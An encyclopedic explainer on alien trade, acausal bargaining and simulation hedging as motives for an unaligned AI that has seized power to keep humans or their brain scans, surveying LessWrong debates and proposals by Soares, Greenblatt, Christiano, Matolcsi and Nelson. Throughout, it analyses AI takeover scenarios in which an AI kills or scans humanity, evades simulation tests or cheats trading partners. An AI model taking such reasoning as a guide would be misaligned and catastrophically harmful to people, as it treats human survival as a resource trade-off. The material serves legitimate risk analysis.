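# Alien trade, acausal bargaining and simulation hedging as reasons for an AI to keep human records

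## Three reasons an AI might keep something of humanity

Alien trade, acausal bargaining and simulation hedging are three reasons a powerful AI might preserve something of humanity even if it placed no value on people. In each case, the AI expects to gain by satisfying another party that wants humans, or information about them, to survive. In alien trade, that party is an alien civilization the AI meets as it spreads through space. In acausal bargaining, it is a civilization so remote that the AI can only reason about it. In simulation hedging, it is the operators of a computer simulation in which the AI may be living.

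The idea dates from a 2007 mailing-list post and appears in a boxed passage in a well-known 2014 book. Most of the later discussion is in posts and comment threads on LessWrong, an internet forum where people argue about the risks of advanced AI. People who think these motives would work disagree about how much of humanity an AI would keep, with answers ranging from stored brain scans to a whole population left in peace.

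### The takeover scenario

The scenario begins after an unaligned AI, one whose goals are not those its makers intended, has taken over. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) defines a takeover as the seizure by such systems of effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilization, other than through bargains with humans that the systems go on to honour. Humans then have nothing to sell and no means of retaliation. The scenario also assumes that the AI has no fondness for humans, in order to isolate what outside motives could do on their own. Many people in the debate doubt this assumption and think that even a faint preference for keeping humans around might save them.

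Left to itself, such an AI would probably destroy humanity as a by-product or a precaution, without any ill will. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the general argument that even a machine that wants only to calculate more digits of pi would benefit from unlimited physical resources and from removing possible threats. Human bodies contain usable resources, and humans might be a threat. *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, gives more specific reasons. The AI could burn living things for energy to get started sooner, and an earlier start would let it reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion carries them out of range. A shell of solar collectors around the sun would freeze the Earth. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and Soares expects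 that taking them apart would be easier than guarding against it. In a reply under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that climate damage from rapid industrial growth mattered more than the shell around the sun.

### Who might pay

The reward needed to change this outcome may be small. Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so a trading partner with a mild interest in humans and a great deal of territory could offer the AI more than it would gain by using the Earth for something else.

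An AI might keep records of humanity to sell to aliens. In this scenario, the AI scans every human brain it can, dismantles the planet and sends out probes. Hundreds of millions of years later, the probes reach a region that another civilization already holds. Some of its members are curious about other evolved species, or sorry for them, and offer matter or technology in exchange for the scans. This alien sale is trade in the everyday sense, because the parties meet and the buyer can examine the scans before agreeing to the exchange. Soares calls it plausible that an AI would save brain states to sell in this way, and he does not rule out that humanity might end up in an alien zoo. One reader asked him why aliens would want such a zoo if the AI did not, then suggested that there are a lot of aliens, so some may care even if the average one doesn't.

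A civilization could also trade with an AI it can never contact. Suppose that somewhere out of reach, perhaps in another branch of a quantum universe, humans built a superintelligence that shared their values and went on to settle many galaxies. They want people to survive on the Earths where an AI without those values took over, but they cannot send help. They can work out what kinds of AI tend to take over there and devote some of their own territory to whatever such an AI values, provided it is the kind that spares people. An AI on one of those Earths that infers this offer may decide to spare people in return.

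Simulation hedging is good behaviour by an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation whose creators would reward it for behaving well. A mature civilization might run many simulations of the period after a new AI has overcome the last human resistance but before it has launched a probe, to see how it treats the people in its power. If the AI killed everyone in such a simulation, it could end the run and lose the reward, while sparing them in the real world would mean giving up only one planet.

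### What the AI could keep

An AI that accepts one of these motives still has to decide what to preserve. It could keep a human record, meaning stored information about people (brain scans, genomes, writings) that isn't run as a mind and so doesn't think or feel. It could keep running uploads, which are brain scans executed as working minds on a computer, giving the people copied some kind of virtual life if such programs are conscious. It could keep a small population of biological humans in a shelter or reserve while it used the rest of the planet. Or it could leave people free to run their own affairs on Earth, with the biosphere intact.

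According to Greenblatt, an AI would need more resources to save the Earth from environmental ruin than to shelter physical people, and more to shelter them than to keep them only as uploads, which might take as little as a trillionth of its resources. Keeping a record should take even less, since storage needs no continuing computation.

The dispute is over which of the four forms of preservation each motive requires. An alien collector might be content with the record. The descendants of humans who lived through the danger might want much more. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes giving an AI ten planets for leaving humans alone on Earth and only two for uploads. An AI that cares only about the reward will choose whichever form of preservation earns it with the fewest resources, so what happens to the humans depends on what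 whoever offers the reward wants.

### Bargains without contact

Acausal trade is a bargain between parties that cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. This could make sense for twins who reason in exactly the same way. They sit in separate rooms, and each can either send the other $1,000 or take $100 for herself. Because they reason identically, they will make the same choice and end up with either $1,000 each or $100 each. Although neither twin's choice causes the other's, a twin who expects her decision to be mirrored has a reason to send the money. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, an essay on decision theory, discusses a similar case called the "psychological twin prisoner's dilemma".

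Trade extends the pattern to parties with different goals. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and would make one planet's worth fewer if it spared its Earth, while a human-descended civilization elsewhere could turn ten of its planets into paperclips in return. The AI would come out nine planets' worth ahead, and the humans would get a living Earth, which they may well value more than ten of their billions of planets. The deal works only if each side can reliably predict whether the other will do its part, and cares about what happens in a place it will never see.

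Whether an AI would honour such a deal depends on how it makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses acts only by what they cause. Under updateless decision theory, it follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it is in. The two theories give different answers in a game with two transparent boxes. One box holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. A player who sees the million and follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because her choice cannot make the million disappear and she gains an extra $1,000. An updateless player leaves the $1,000 behind, because before looking she would have wanted to be the kind of person who does, since those are the people who find the million. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a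 close relative of updateless decision theory, grants that most people who take one box end up rich and most who take both do not, but still holds that taking both is rational.

An AI that has conquered the Earth and is sure that its world is real is like the player who can see into the boxes. Nothing it does to its humans will cause anyone in another branch to make a paperclip. If it reasons causally, it will use the Earth for its own ends, whereas an updateless AI might keep to the policy that does best across all the worlds it could have found itself in. Simulators can also influence an AI that reasons causally, because inside a simulation good conduct does cause the reward. Greenblatt therefore describes simulation as a way to trade acausally with AIs that are naive about decision theory. Matolcsi goes further and treats his own simulation scheme as essentially acausal trade, though easier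 to think about clearly.

### Simulations and measure

Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument gives an AI reason to suspect that its world is simulated, and he later applied the argument to machines in particular. A new superintelligence uses only a small part of one planet's resources, so a mature civilization could simulate a great many of them using little of its own resources. If a fair share of mature civilizations do this, then most AIs that appear to be new superintelligences are simulated, and an AI that cannot tell the difference should think that it probably is too.

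Suppose one of 100 civilizations solves alignment and later runs 1,000 simulated AI takeovers, while the other 99 suffer real ones. Of the 1,099 AIs that appear to have conquered Earth, 1,000, or about 91 percent, are in simulations. This calculation assumes that the AIs cannot detect the simulations and that each AI counts equally.

Possible worlds or quantum branches may not count equally in a calculation that supposes many of them exist. The weight each one carries is its measure. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, an event with a 10 percent chance happens in some branches and not in others, and the branches where it happens have a total measure of 0.1, however many there are. Philosophers disagree about whether they can prove that rational agents should weigh outcomes by measure or must assume it.

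In a trade between branches, the value of what each side offers depends on its branch's measure. To an AI that weights branches by measure and wants as much matter as possible, ten planets in a branch of measure 0.1 are worth one planet in a branch of measure 1. Soares uses this point to argue against the whole idea, in comments that Matolcsi quotes. If humanity is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from solving alignment, the branches where it succeeds have a measure of 2⁻⁷⁵, about one part in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors there offered everything they owned, they would struggle to buy a single star for the humans in branches where alignment fails. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that. He also sees no reason to calculate them from the present day, when the result may be nearly settled, rather than from 200 years ago, when much more was undecided.

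### Rolf Nelson's deterrent

The earliest version that Matolcsi knows of is one Rolf Nelson posted in August 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and other far-future technology. Nelson imagined two futures. In one, people invent a friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do so. Nelson asked what a person in 2007 could do about the rogue AI if nothing could make its arrival less likely.

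Nelson proposed making a public promise. If the friendly AI arrives, then in about 2050 the person who made the promise will ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs, goals and observations, and will run the copy until it believes it is about to decide the fate of mankind. If the copy attacks, its keeper shuts it down before it finishes calculation C. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and finds a harmless way to do the calculation, it may finish. The rogue of 2040 has read the whole internet, including this promise, and cannot be certain whether it is the original or the copy. Nelson had a second version for people who doubted their own ingenuity. They would ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best, and then act as if they had made it in 2007.

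Let *p* be the probability the rogue AI gives to being the original, *b* its chance of completing C if it is the original and takes the Earth for hardware, and *g* its chance if it behaves. An attack can succeed only if the AI is the original, so attacking gives an overall chance of *p* × *b*. Behaving gives *g* whether it is the original or the copy. The promise therefore deters the AI when *g* is greater than *p* × *b*. For example, if seizing the Earth would raise its chance of success from 90 to 99 percent, a 10 percent probability of being the copy is enough to deter it.

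Nobody could simulate every rogue AI that might have existed, because there is no limit to the calculations an AI might want to perform. Simulating a random sample of the likely ones might be enough, as long as each AI thought it probable enough that the sample included something like itself.

Nelson soon found a forerunner in the philosopher Adam Elga, who wrote in 2004 about a Dr. Evil who learns that somebody has made a perfect duplicate of him, and that the duplicate will be tortured unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil cannot tell whether he is the original or the duplicate. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but admitted some discomfort with this. In the blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson (2007) suspected that Elga himself would not surrender.

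On the same blog, Nelson listed six ways his plan could go wrong. Flawed reasoning might lead the AI to reject the simulation hypothesis. Its makers might build in an axiom that its world is real, or an evolutionary process might produce the same axiom because it was useful. The AI might create a large number of simulated copies of itself. It might have a goal that refers explicitly to things outside any simulation, or a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it with rewards and punishments. It might also destroy the world before it considered simulations. Nelson later added that this last case could still be a partial win if the AI changed its mind and recreated a world for humans to live in. To bring back the same people, it would need to have kept information about them, so his addition already implies a form of stored human record. He rated the plan's chance of working as small but not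 negligible.

*Message to Any Future AI*, a later paper addressed to AIs, adopts this proposal, which it calls "Rolf Nelson's attack", as part of its argument that any AI reading it is probably in a simulation with many levels, where the simulator is testing the AI's benevolence to humans.

### Anthropic capture and the later debate

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for influencing an AI through its belief that it is probably in a simulation. He classed it among "incentive methods", which control an AI by rewarding good behaviour, and argued that its force would depend on what the AI wants. An AI that values twice as many paperclips twice as much will act much as if its world were certainly real, because the real universe contains far more matter than a simulated one and its choices there affect far more paperclips. An AI that wants only 45 virtual paperclips,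 or a few cryptographic tokens that somebody has already generated, can get them just as easily in a simulation, so its guesses about what simulators reward may govern its behaviour almost entirely. Bostrom thought that such an AI might decline to take over the world even when it could, deterred by "a mere line in the sand" and a simulator who might not exist. He added in a note that nobody had yet fully analysed the implications of other esoteric considerations like this one.

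Nelson's rogue AI, with its 400 decimal places, is easily satisfied. To influence an AI that always wants more, the simulators have to offer something outside the simulation, which is why Matolcsi's scheme offers real planets in the simulators' own universe. Matolcsi also asks for less than Bostrom, who hoped for an AI that would never seize power. The more recent debate assumes the AI has seized power and concerns what happens to people afterwards.

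That debate took shape in 2022, when *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* answered people who expected, on game-theoretic grounds, that a paperclip maximizer would leave humanity a few stars. Soares, who wrote it, called it a common confusion to think that AIs capable of updateless reasoning would be friendly to one another. His 2023 post was about an AI with no interest in humans at all, and he made his remark about selling brain states to aliens in the comments, replying to Christiano. In September 2024, Matolcsi replied that Soares had refuted only weak versions of the simulation argument, and offered a stronger one in which successful humans test simulated AIs and reward those that leave people alone. In September 2025, Greenblatt listed alien buyers, acausal trade and simulations among the reasons an AI might keep people alive, and guessed that about half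 of the people living at the time of a takeover would die.

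## The view that stored copies are all the AI would keep

Several people think an AI might kill everyone on Earth but keep enough information to bring them back, in case an alien, a simulator or a distant civilization later wanted them. They have argued for this in scattered comment threads, and they call it possible rather than certain. Soares, who has written the most about it, mainly expects oblivion and sees only a small chance of a sale to aliens.

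### Brain-states for sale

Soares raised the sale of brain-states in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, but said he would still call the result death. He could see no plausible future in which humanity avoided death in the ordinary sense, with everyone's bodies burning in what he called "an omnicidal fire". He treated whatever came afterwards as a kind of afterlife, such as restoration by aliens, rescue simulations (in which a distant civilization re-creates lost people with its own resources) or anthropic immortality (the idea that a person can only ever find herself in a future where some version of her survives). He saw no need to mention these each time he warned people about AI, pointing out that most people profess to believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that heaven may follow.

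One commenter thought this mattered more than Soares allowed, because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them they will almost certainly die, if that isn't true, would frighten them into supporting a cause they might otherwise rank lower. The commenter compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares replied that he did not find his wording misleading, and guessed that people who say they care mainly about those close to them would change their minds on reflection.

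Two people could expect the same events and report very different odds of extinction, depending on what they count as killing. Another commenter under the same post put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 percent of people at about 50 percent, and later lowered the estimate to roughly 20 percent. The commenter did not count freezing everyone's brains and reviving them later as killing, but Soares probably would.

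In 2024 Soares returned to the subject in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He doubted that payments from other quantum branches would help humans more than the sale of their brain-states to nearby aliens. He suggested that a fair summary of the outlook is that AIs will kill everyone, with the caveat that aliens might pay for the brain-states and "hopefully mostly do nice things with them".

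In the same thread Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accepted the general form of Matolcsi's argument but not its conclusion that the AI would leave people alive. He wrote that this would surprise him, because an AI that could not turn its home planet into the ideal base would lose a noticeable share of the future. He thought the AI might instead do "some quick brain scans" and revive humanity a few years later. Such scans would let it clear the planet at once and still honour a bargain about humans soon afterwards, whereas in Soares's version they might wait in storage for an alien buyer.

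### What makes a record attractive

Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart as soon as it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Their remaining value would lie in the information that evolution and history have produced in them, which the AI can save without saving the people. A commenter on Soares's 2023 post wrote that even an AI with no feeling for humans could use this information for trade, science, and insurance against the reactions of other powerful beings.

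Living people, unlike stored records, could try to build the rival superintelligence that worries Soares and hide the work from an AI that was watching them. The commenter who raised trade and science thought the danger small, because even several superintelligent guards for every human would use few resources compared with keeping the humans fed. If so, keeping only records would save the AI less trouble than Soares supposes, though it would still save some.

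An archive also leaves the AI free to change its mind. If it kills everyone without scanning them, it can't undo the decision when it later learns that somebody would have traded for them. With the scans in storage, it can study the matter for as long as it likes before reviving the people or selling or erasing the scans.

Living people could give the AI some of the same freedom. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the thread that an AI could leave humanity alive until it could run powerful simulations, use them to find out whether a trade was worth making, and kill everyone then if it was not. Greenblatt replied that most of the burden of sparing people falls early, before the AI is really smart. Killing everyone and scanning their brains would presumably reduce that burden a great deal, he added, "but people obviously don't want this". Greenblatt thinks outside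 compensation could well save lives, so his agreement about the burden counts for more than it would from someone who expected extinction anyway.

Records take fewer resources to keep than a living population, but the case for a records-only future also depends on how much more aliens would offer for the living population. Suppose that keeping records takes 1 unit of resources and sustaining a living population takes 1,000. If aliens would offer 500 units for the records, the AI would gain 499. It would gain more by sparing people only if the aliens offered more than 1,499 units for a living population.

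### The size of the archive

By a rough calculation, the records would take up little room. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where nerve cells signal to one another. If ten bytes are enough to describe each one, a scan fills about a petabyte, or 10¹⁵ bytes. Electron microscopy gives a much higher figure. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues, 2024) describes a scan of a single cubic millimetre of brain that took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 1.7 million petabytes.

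Stored copies of 8.2 billion people would take up between 8.2 × 10²⁴ and about 1.4 × 10³¹ bytes. Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski (2017), in *DNA Fountain enables a robust and efficient storage architecture*, reported storing data in DNA at 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, the copies would weigh about 38 tonnes on the low estimate and 65 million tonnes on the high one. Even the high figure is only about one part in 90 trillion of the Earth's mass, and an advanced AI could presumably store data more densely than a human laboratory. It could also discard the scan images once it had worked out the brain's wiring, although nobody yet knows how much detail a scan must capture to preserve a mind.

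The AI might give up far more resources to make the scans than to store them. To cover everyone in a year, it would have to scan about 260 people every second. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay in settling the universe puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. If scanning delayed the first probes by even a few days, the AI would lose much more from the delay than from storing the scans. Scanning might not delay them at all, since some machines could scan brains while others built probes. The AI could also scan only a sample of people. A buyer curious about the species might be satisfied with a few million, or a few thousand.

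The AI would also need brain scanners, which it might not have invented yet if it had only just seized power. Anyone it killed with a bomb or a fire in the meantime would leave nothing to scan. To keep a full record, it would have to leave people alive until the scanners were ready or freeze their brains. The frozen brains would take up little space. At about 1.3 kilograms each, 8.2 billion brains weigh about 11 million tonnes, less than the DNA needed to store microscope images of them. The view that an AI would keep only copies is therefore most plausible for a quick, orderly takeover, because in a long war many people would die without leaving a copy.

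### When the buyers arrive

The prospect of selling to aliens gives an AI more reason to keep records of people than to keep people alive, because the aliens are probably far away. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding civilization is at least 100 million light-years away, reasoning that if such civilizations were more common, one would already have taken the Earth. If one started spreading from that distance at the same time as the AI, and both traveled at almost the speed of light, their probes would meet about halfway after some 50 million years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

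Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimated a longer wait, concluding that humanity's descendants could meet an expanding alien civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. They fitted a model of such civilizations to the number of difficult steps in the history of life on Earth and to the absence of any visible alien territory. The model was meant to explain why humans appeared so early. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so if life can arise on the planets around them, most advanced life should appear far in the future. The researchers proposed that expanding civilizations will fill the universe before then and leave no room for latecomers.

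This estimate depends on humans being early. If planets around small stars are seldom habitable, there is much less to explain, and the nearest expanding civilization could be far more distant or might not exist. An AI could not settle this from Earth in its first few years, but an archive would take so few resources that it wouldn't have to. It could send copies out with its probes and erase them a billion years later if no other civilization had appeared.

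Matolcsi wants the AI to leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, but a living population would not stay the same for that long. Two hundred million years ago, the ancestors of today's humans were animals the size of shrews, and people with advanced technology could change themselves far faster than natural selection changed those animals. The people living at the end would surely have little in common with those the AI had spared. An alien collector who wanted humans as they were at the time of the takeover would therefore need a record of them, though someone who wanted the people of that time to live out their lives and raise children would not have this reason to prefer the archive.

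Records are also easier to carry over long distances. In the example above, the two civilizations meet 50 million light-years from Earth. Every probe could carry at least part of the archive, so the AI would have something to offer as soon as it met a buyer. If it had kept its humans alive at home, it would have to send them, or news of them, across that distance before the buyer could receive anything. It could settle people at the frontier instead, but it would need scans, embryos or other records to do that without using many resources.

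### Closing the deal

The buyer and seller would each have reason to distrust the other. An AI able to build convincing minds could fill its archive with people who had never lived, and the buyer could read the scans during an inspection and then refuse to pay. The AI could sell the same archive to any number of customers, but later sales would be harder because the first buyer could resell it too.

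Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligences could overcome this kind of mistrust. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe how two superintelligences could supervise the building of a third that both trusted. The two would hand power to it in small steps until it could carry out the deal. In a sale to aliens, the third AI could check the archive in private and release the scans and the payment together.

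The two sides might also make a binding agreement by reading each other's minds. In 2014, Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied a simplified form of this with programs that could read one another's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two versions of FairBot will cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. If the AI and a civilization could examine each other in this way, the civilization would know whether the AI intended to hand over genuine scans, and the AI would know whether the civilization intended to pay.

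Humans can't examine an AI's mind in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to a used-car customer who can't tell a working car from a broken one. The salesman deals honestly with mechanics and brings out the broken cars for everyone else. The two conclude that a superintelligence would not give up even a small amount of resources to keep a promise it made to humans when it was weaker. On this view, people could not save their lives by bargaining before a takeover, but aliens who arrived much later might well be able to buy copies of them.

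Even an AI that cared a little about humans might not keep the originals. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to have such a slight preference, but he does not expect it to save anyone. He suggests that people who want to preserve nature might alter it deeply in the process, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI with a slight fondness for something human-like might do the same to humanity and end up with an improved replica, which he also counts as killing the originals.

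### From hidden testers to open buyers

After losing an argument, Soares came to believe that some simulation schemes amount to a needlessly complicated sale to aliens. If he is right, simulators may give the AI no more reason to keep people alive than alien traders do.

At first he held that successful civilizations would struggle to help the right people. They would not know which doomed species had really existed, so they would have to spread their simulations and payments over an enormous number that might have existed. He pictured the real species as thin, wiggly curves on a disk, where it is easy to choose a random point but very hard to choose one that lies on a curve. Payments spread so widely might leave almost nothing for any particular species.

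Matolcsi offered Soares a bet on the question, and while they were working out the terms, he persuaded Soares that the argument was wrong. One of Matolcsi's reasons was that a civilization could use real species as test cases instead of inventing them. It could watch its own territory for a species about to launch an unaligned AI, hide from that AI, and see how it treated its makers. The AI would see what looked like an empty universe, as it would in a simulation. Soares noted that there might be no such species nearby and that hiding might take a lot of resources, but he accepted that the arrangement was possible.

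Soares then asked what the hiding was for, arguing that a civilization that showed itself could get the "same result, less cruft". Suppose the hidden civilization promises to pay the AI two stars if it gives one to the humans who made it. If the AI complies, it gains one star overall, the humans have one and the civilization has spent two. If the civilization shows itself instead, it can buy the humans from the AI for one star and give them another to live around, which leaves all three with the same totals.

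The open version requires only that some humans be left to buy, so the AI has to expect such purchases early enough to save copies of its makers, as Soares acknowledged. It doesn't have to keep them alive, because a buyer that can trade two stars for humans presumably has the resources to run their scans. Soares thus turns an argument for sparing people into an argument for recording them. He also thinks the open version gives a better idea of who the buyers would be. Some would be honouring agreements, but many would be acting on their own impulses, and what they did with the copies would depend on those impulses.

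The equivalence holds for the stars but may not extend to the people. A civilization that watches the takeover as it happens can reward the AI only if everyone survives, whether it hides or shows itself at the start. But a buyer that arrives 50 million years later can't save anyone who died at the beginning. The most it can do is pay less for scans than for a living population, which will influence the AI only if the AI foresees it. Soares's reduction therefore works best for payers who would be content with copies, and it doesn't show that most would be.

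It also doesn't cover every kind of simulation. In Soares's example, the AI owns real humans whom the other civilization wants. In an ordinary computer simulation, the operators already have the simulated humans on their own machines, so the AI has nothing to sell them and can earn the reward only by how it behaves. Matolcsi still wants future people to run such simulations as well as buy the makers of real AIs. An AI that had searched everywhere it could reach and found no friendly aliens would have no hope of a buyer, but it might still worry that it was in a test.

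The commenter dxu thought that Soares had conceded too much about such tests. dxu argued that simulators working from guesses would mostly create worlds that matched nothing real. An ideal reasoner that knew the probability of every possible world could compare its surroundings with these guesses, and if no simulators had happened to produce a world exactly like its own, it would correctly conclude that it was not in a simulation. No real AI could reason this perfectly, and dxu was unsure how far the argument applied to real ones. Soares agreed that a superintelligence might be hard to fool, and that simulators could buy much less from it if so. He didn't think this changed much, since aliens could still hide from a real AI in their own territory, and the whole question came down to "maybe we'll get sold to aliens". An AI convinced by dxu could ignore most computer simulations and still have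 a use for its archive if it expected to meet aliens.

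## The view that the same motives would keep people alive

Christiano, Greenblatt and Matolcsi think the same motives could lead an AI to keep people alive as well as store their brain scans. They argue that an AI able to reach billions of galaxies would give up very little by sparing people, and that many of those who might reward it would want humans alive. All three still regard an AI takeover as a disaster. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

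### The cost of delay

In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano asked Soares to estimate what an AI would gain by killing everyone. His own guess was between a trillionth and a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Most of that gain would come from avoiding a delay. An AI that built industry as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill a great many people, so it would have to slow down for a while to keep the Earth livable. Christiano guessed that this would set it back by about a month rather than a year. Soares's institute expects AI to advance much faster, and on that view he thought the delay should be only hours or days.

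He considered the other gains Soares had listed negligible. Burning the biosphere would speed up a powerful AI only slightly, and guarding against humans could take much less than a trillionth of its resources.

Delay matters because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that light leaving the Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. Less than 5 percent of observable galaxies lie within this distance, and the number is falling. Light that leaves a year later will have a reach about one light-year shorter, measured by today's distances between galaxies. The radius of the reachable universe therefore shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion each year, and its volume by about one part in 5.5 billion.

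This agrees with Ord's (2020) estimate in *The precipice* that the annual loss is about one part in five billion. He thinks this proportion matters more than the number of galaxies and gives humanity no reason to rush. Matolcsi's figure of three galaxies a year, taken from Ord, fits the same rate if about 15 billion galaxies are still within reach.

If an AI loses one part in 5.5 billion of what it could reach for each year it waits, a delay of a month, which is Christiano's guess, would lose it one part in 66 billion. A delay of two days would lose it a trillionth, and a delay of five and a half years would lose it a billionth.

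These figures apply to an AI with no rivals. Christiano thought humanity would most likely die after a takeover because of conflict between powerful AIs. A head start of a couple of days would gain the AIs almost nothing as a group, but it could win one of them a much larger share of all resources, and that AI might not stop to protect anyone. Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, and suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how easily a single AI could gain a decisive lead. If Soares is right about how easily that could happen, the winner would lose less by waiting.

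Aliens could be rivals too, because each year of delay would let an expanding civilization take territory the AI could have had. Matolcsi assumes the nearest one is 100 million light-years away and puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year. The loss could be about three times that if such civilizations lay in every direction and started at the same time as the AI, because each year of delay would bring the border, 50 million light-years out, half a light-year closer on every side. A month's delay would then lose the AI about one part in 400 million, which is more than Christiano's upper figure. The nearby aliens who might buy humans from an AI would therefore also increase what the AI would lose by keeping those humans alive.

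### Shelters and scanners

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* ranks saving the Earth's environment as the most demanding option, but even that would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Shelters would take less, and uploads perhaps a trillionth.

In the comments, Greenblatt explained how an AI could shelter people with little delay. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause if necessary while it moved people in, then resume expanding and improve the shelters as it grew richer. He thought this would probably delay it by less than a month, and almost certainly by less than a year. To keep the Earth habitable, the AI would have to do more of its early building in space, which he thought would add less than three years and probably less than one. At Ord's rate, a three-year delay would lose about one part in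 1.8 billion.

One commenter doubted that keeping people alive for generations could take only about a thousand times as many resources as keeping them in storage. Greenblatt replied that long-term upkeep hardly matters, because giving humans a whole star a few decades after the takeover would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's resources. He said that the time spent rounding people up at the beginning does matter, but the AI would have to do this whether it scanned people or sheltered them, and he thought the two delays were comparable. The commenter agreed that the early delay was the main question but still thought that a lot of galaxies would be lost.

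Greenblatt's reply weakens the case for keeping only records. An AI that has already gathered everyone in one place saves little by scanning and killing them instead of housing them. If the rest of its work has to wait during the scanning, a trillionth of its resources also covers very little scanning time. To get through 8.2 billion people in two days, it would have to scan about 47,000 every second. It could avoid most of the delay by scanning only a sample of people, but it could shelter a sample instead.

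### A billionth of the universe

Another commenter objected that a billionth of the universe is still an enormous amount. Even if saving the Earth lost the AI only one galaxy, that galaxy might contain a hundred billion stars, and an AI that slightly liked humans would probably like what it could do with those stars much more. The commenter compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will buy only peaches, unless they want variety, rather than spend 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples.

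A third commenter estimated how much computing power an AI would give up by keeping people alive. Keeping one person comfortable might tie up about 100 times that person's weight in matter. The best possible computer made from that matter could perform about 10³⁹ operations in a second, which would take all the world's computers about 3 billion years. The commenter therefore thought an unaligned AI would never leave humans in biological form.

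Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant a willingness to devote between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources to something, and to keep doing so after learning that one is extremely rich. He would call the fruit buyer's attitude a slight preference, which gives way whenever something better is available. He thought that people often care slightly in his sense, and wrote that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter wouldn't share this reluctance.

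Christiano had made a similar comparison with human spending. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend much more than that on the environment, on the good treatment of fictional characters, or on respect for gods they were fairly sure didn't exist. Greenblatt's critics replied that an AI need not resemble people in this way. One called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring scale, because the habit would interfere with its other abilities.

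Greenblatt's definition shows his position is consistent, but not that AIs will care in the way he describes. The argument matters less for an AI that acts only for a reward. If saving humans loses it one galaxy and somebody gives it two, it gains however much it values galaxies. But whoever gives it the galaxies has to care enough about humans to give them up. Christiano thinks humans would do so, because they would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. Soares doubts that successful civilizations would have enough resources to save everyone who needed it.

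### Matolcsi's test

Matolcsi's scheme in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* assumes a future in which people have built a superintelligence that shares their values and have settled a large part of the universe. They use a small fraction of their resources to simulate a great many societies that are about to build advanced AI. Each simulation has to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world but hasn't had time to build anything much cleverer. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the operators could let life evolve on real planets, watch it with tiny robots and surround each planet with a shell of fake stars.

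When an unaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the operators watch what it does. To pass the test, it must bring the situation under control and stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, while otherwise doing people no harm. It must then rewrite its own code so that it can never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may interfere only as much as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out with some new technology.

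The AI has to make this commitment before it becomes much smarter or learns much more about its world. At first it can't tell whether it is in a simulation, but it might work this out later. As it spread through space, it would grow more confident that its world was real, because simulators would be unlikely to create so much. If it could wait until then to decide, it would spare people in the simulations and kill them in the real world. Matolcsi therefore counts it as a failure if the AI investigates first, for example by building far more intelligent successors, colonizing space on a large scale, or running huge calculations to strain the simulators' computers. Once it has made the commitment, it can conquer the rest of the universe.

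A promise that will last a billion years is hard to write into code. The AI has to make sure that every later version of itself will keep the promise, which is much the same problem its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi would let the AI take as long as it needed, and he points out that the AI would be wise to solve this problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself.

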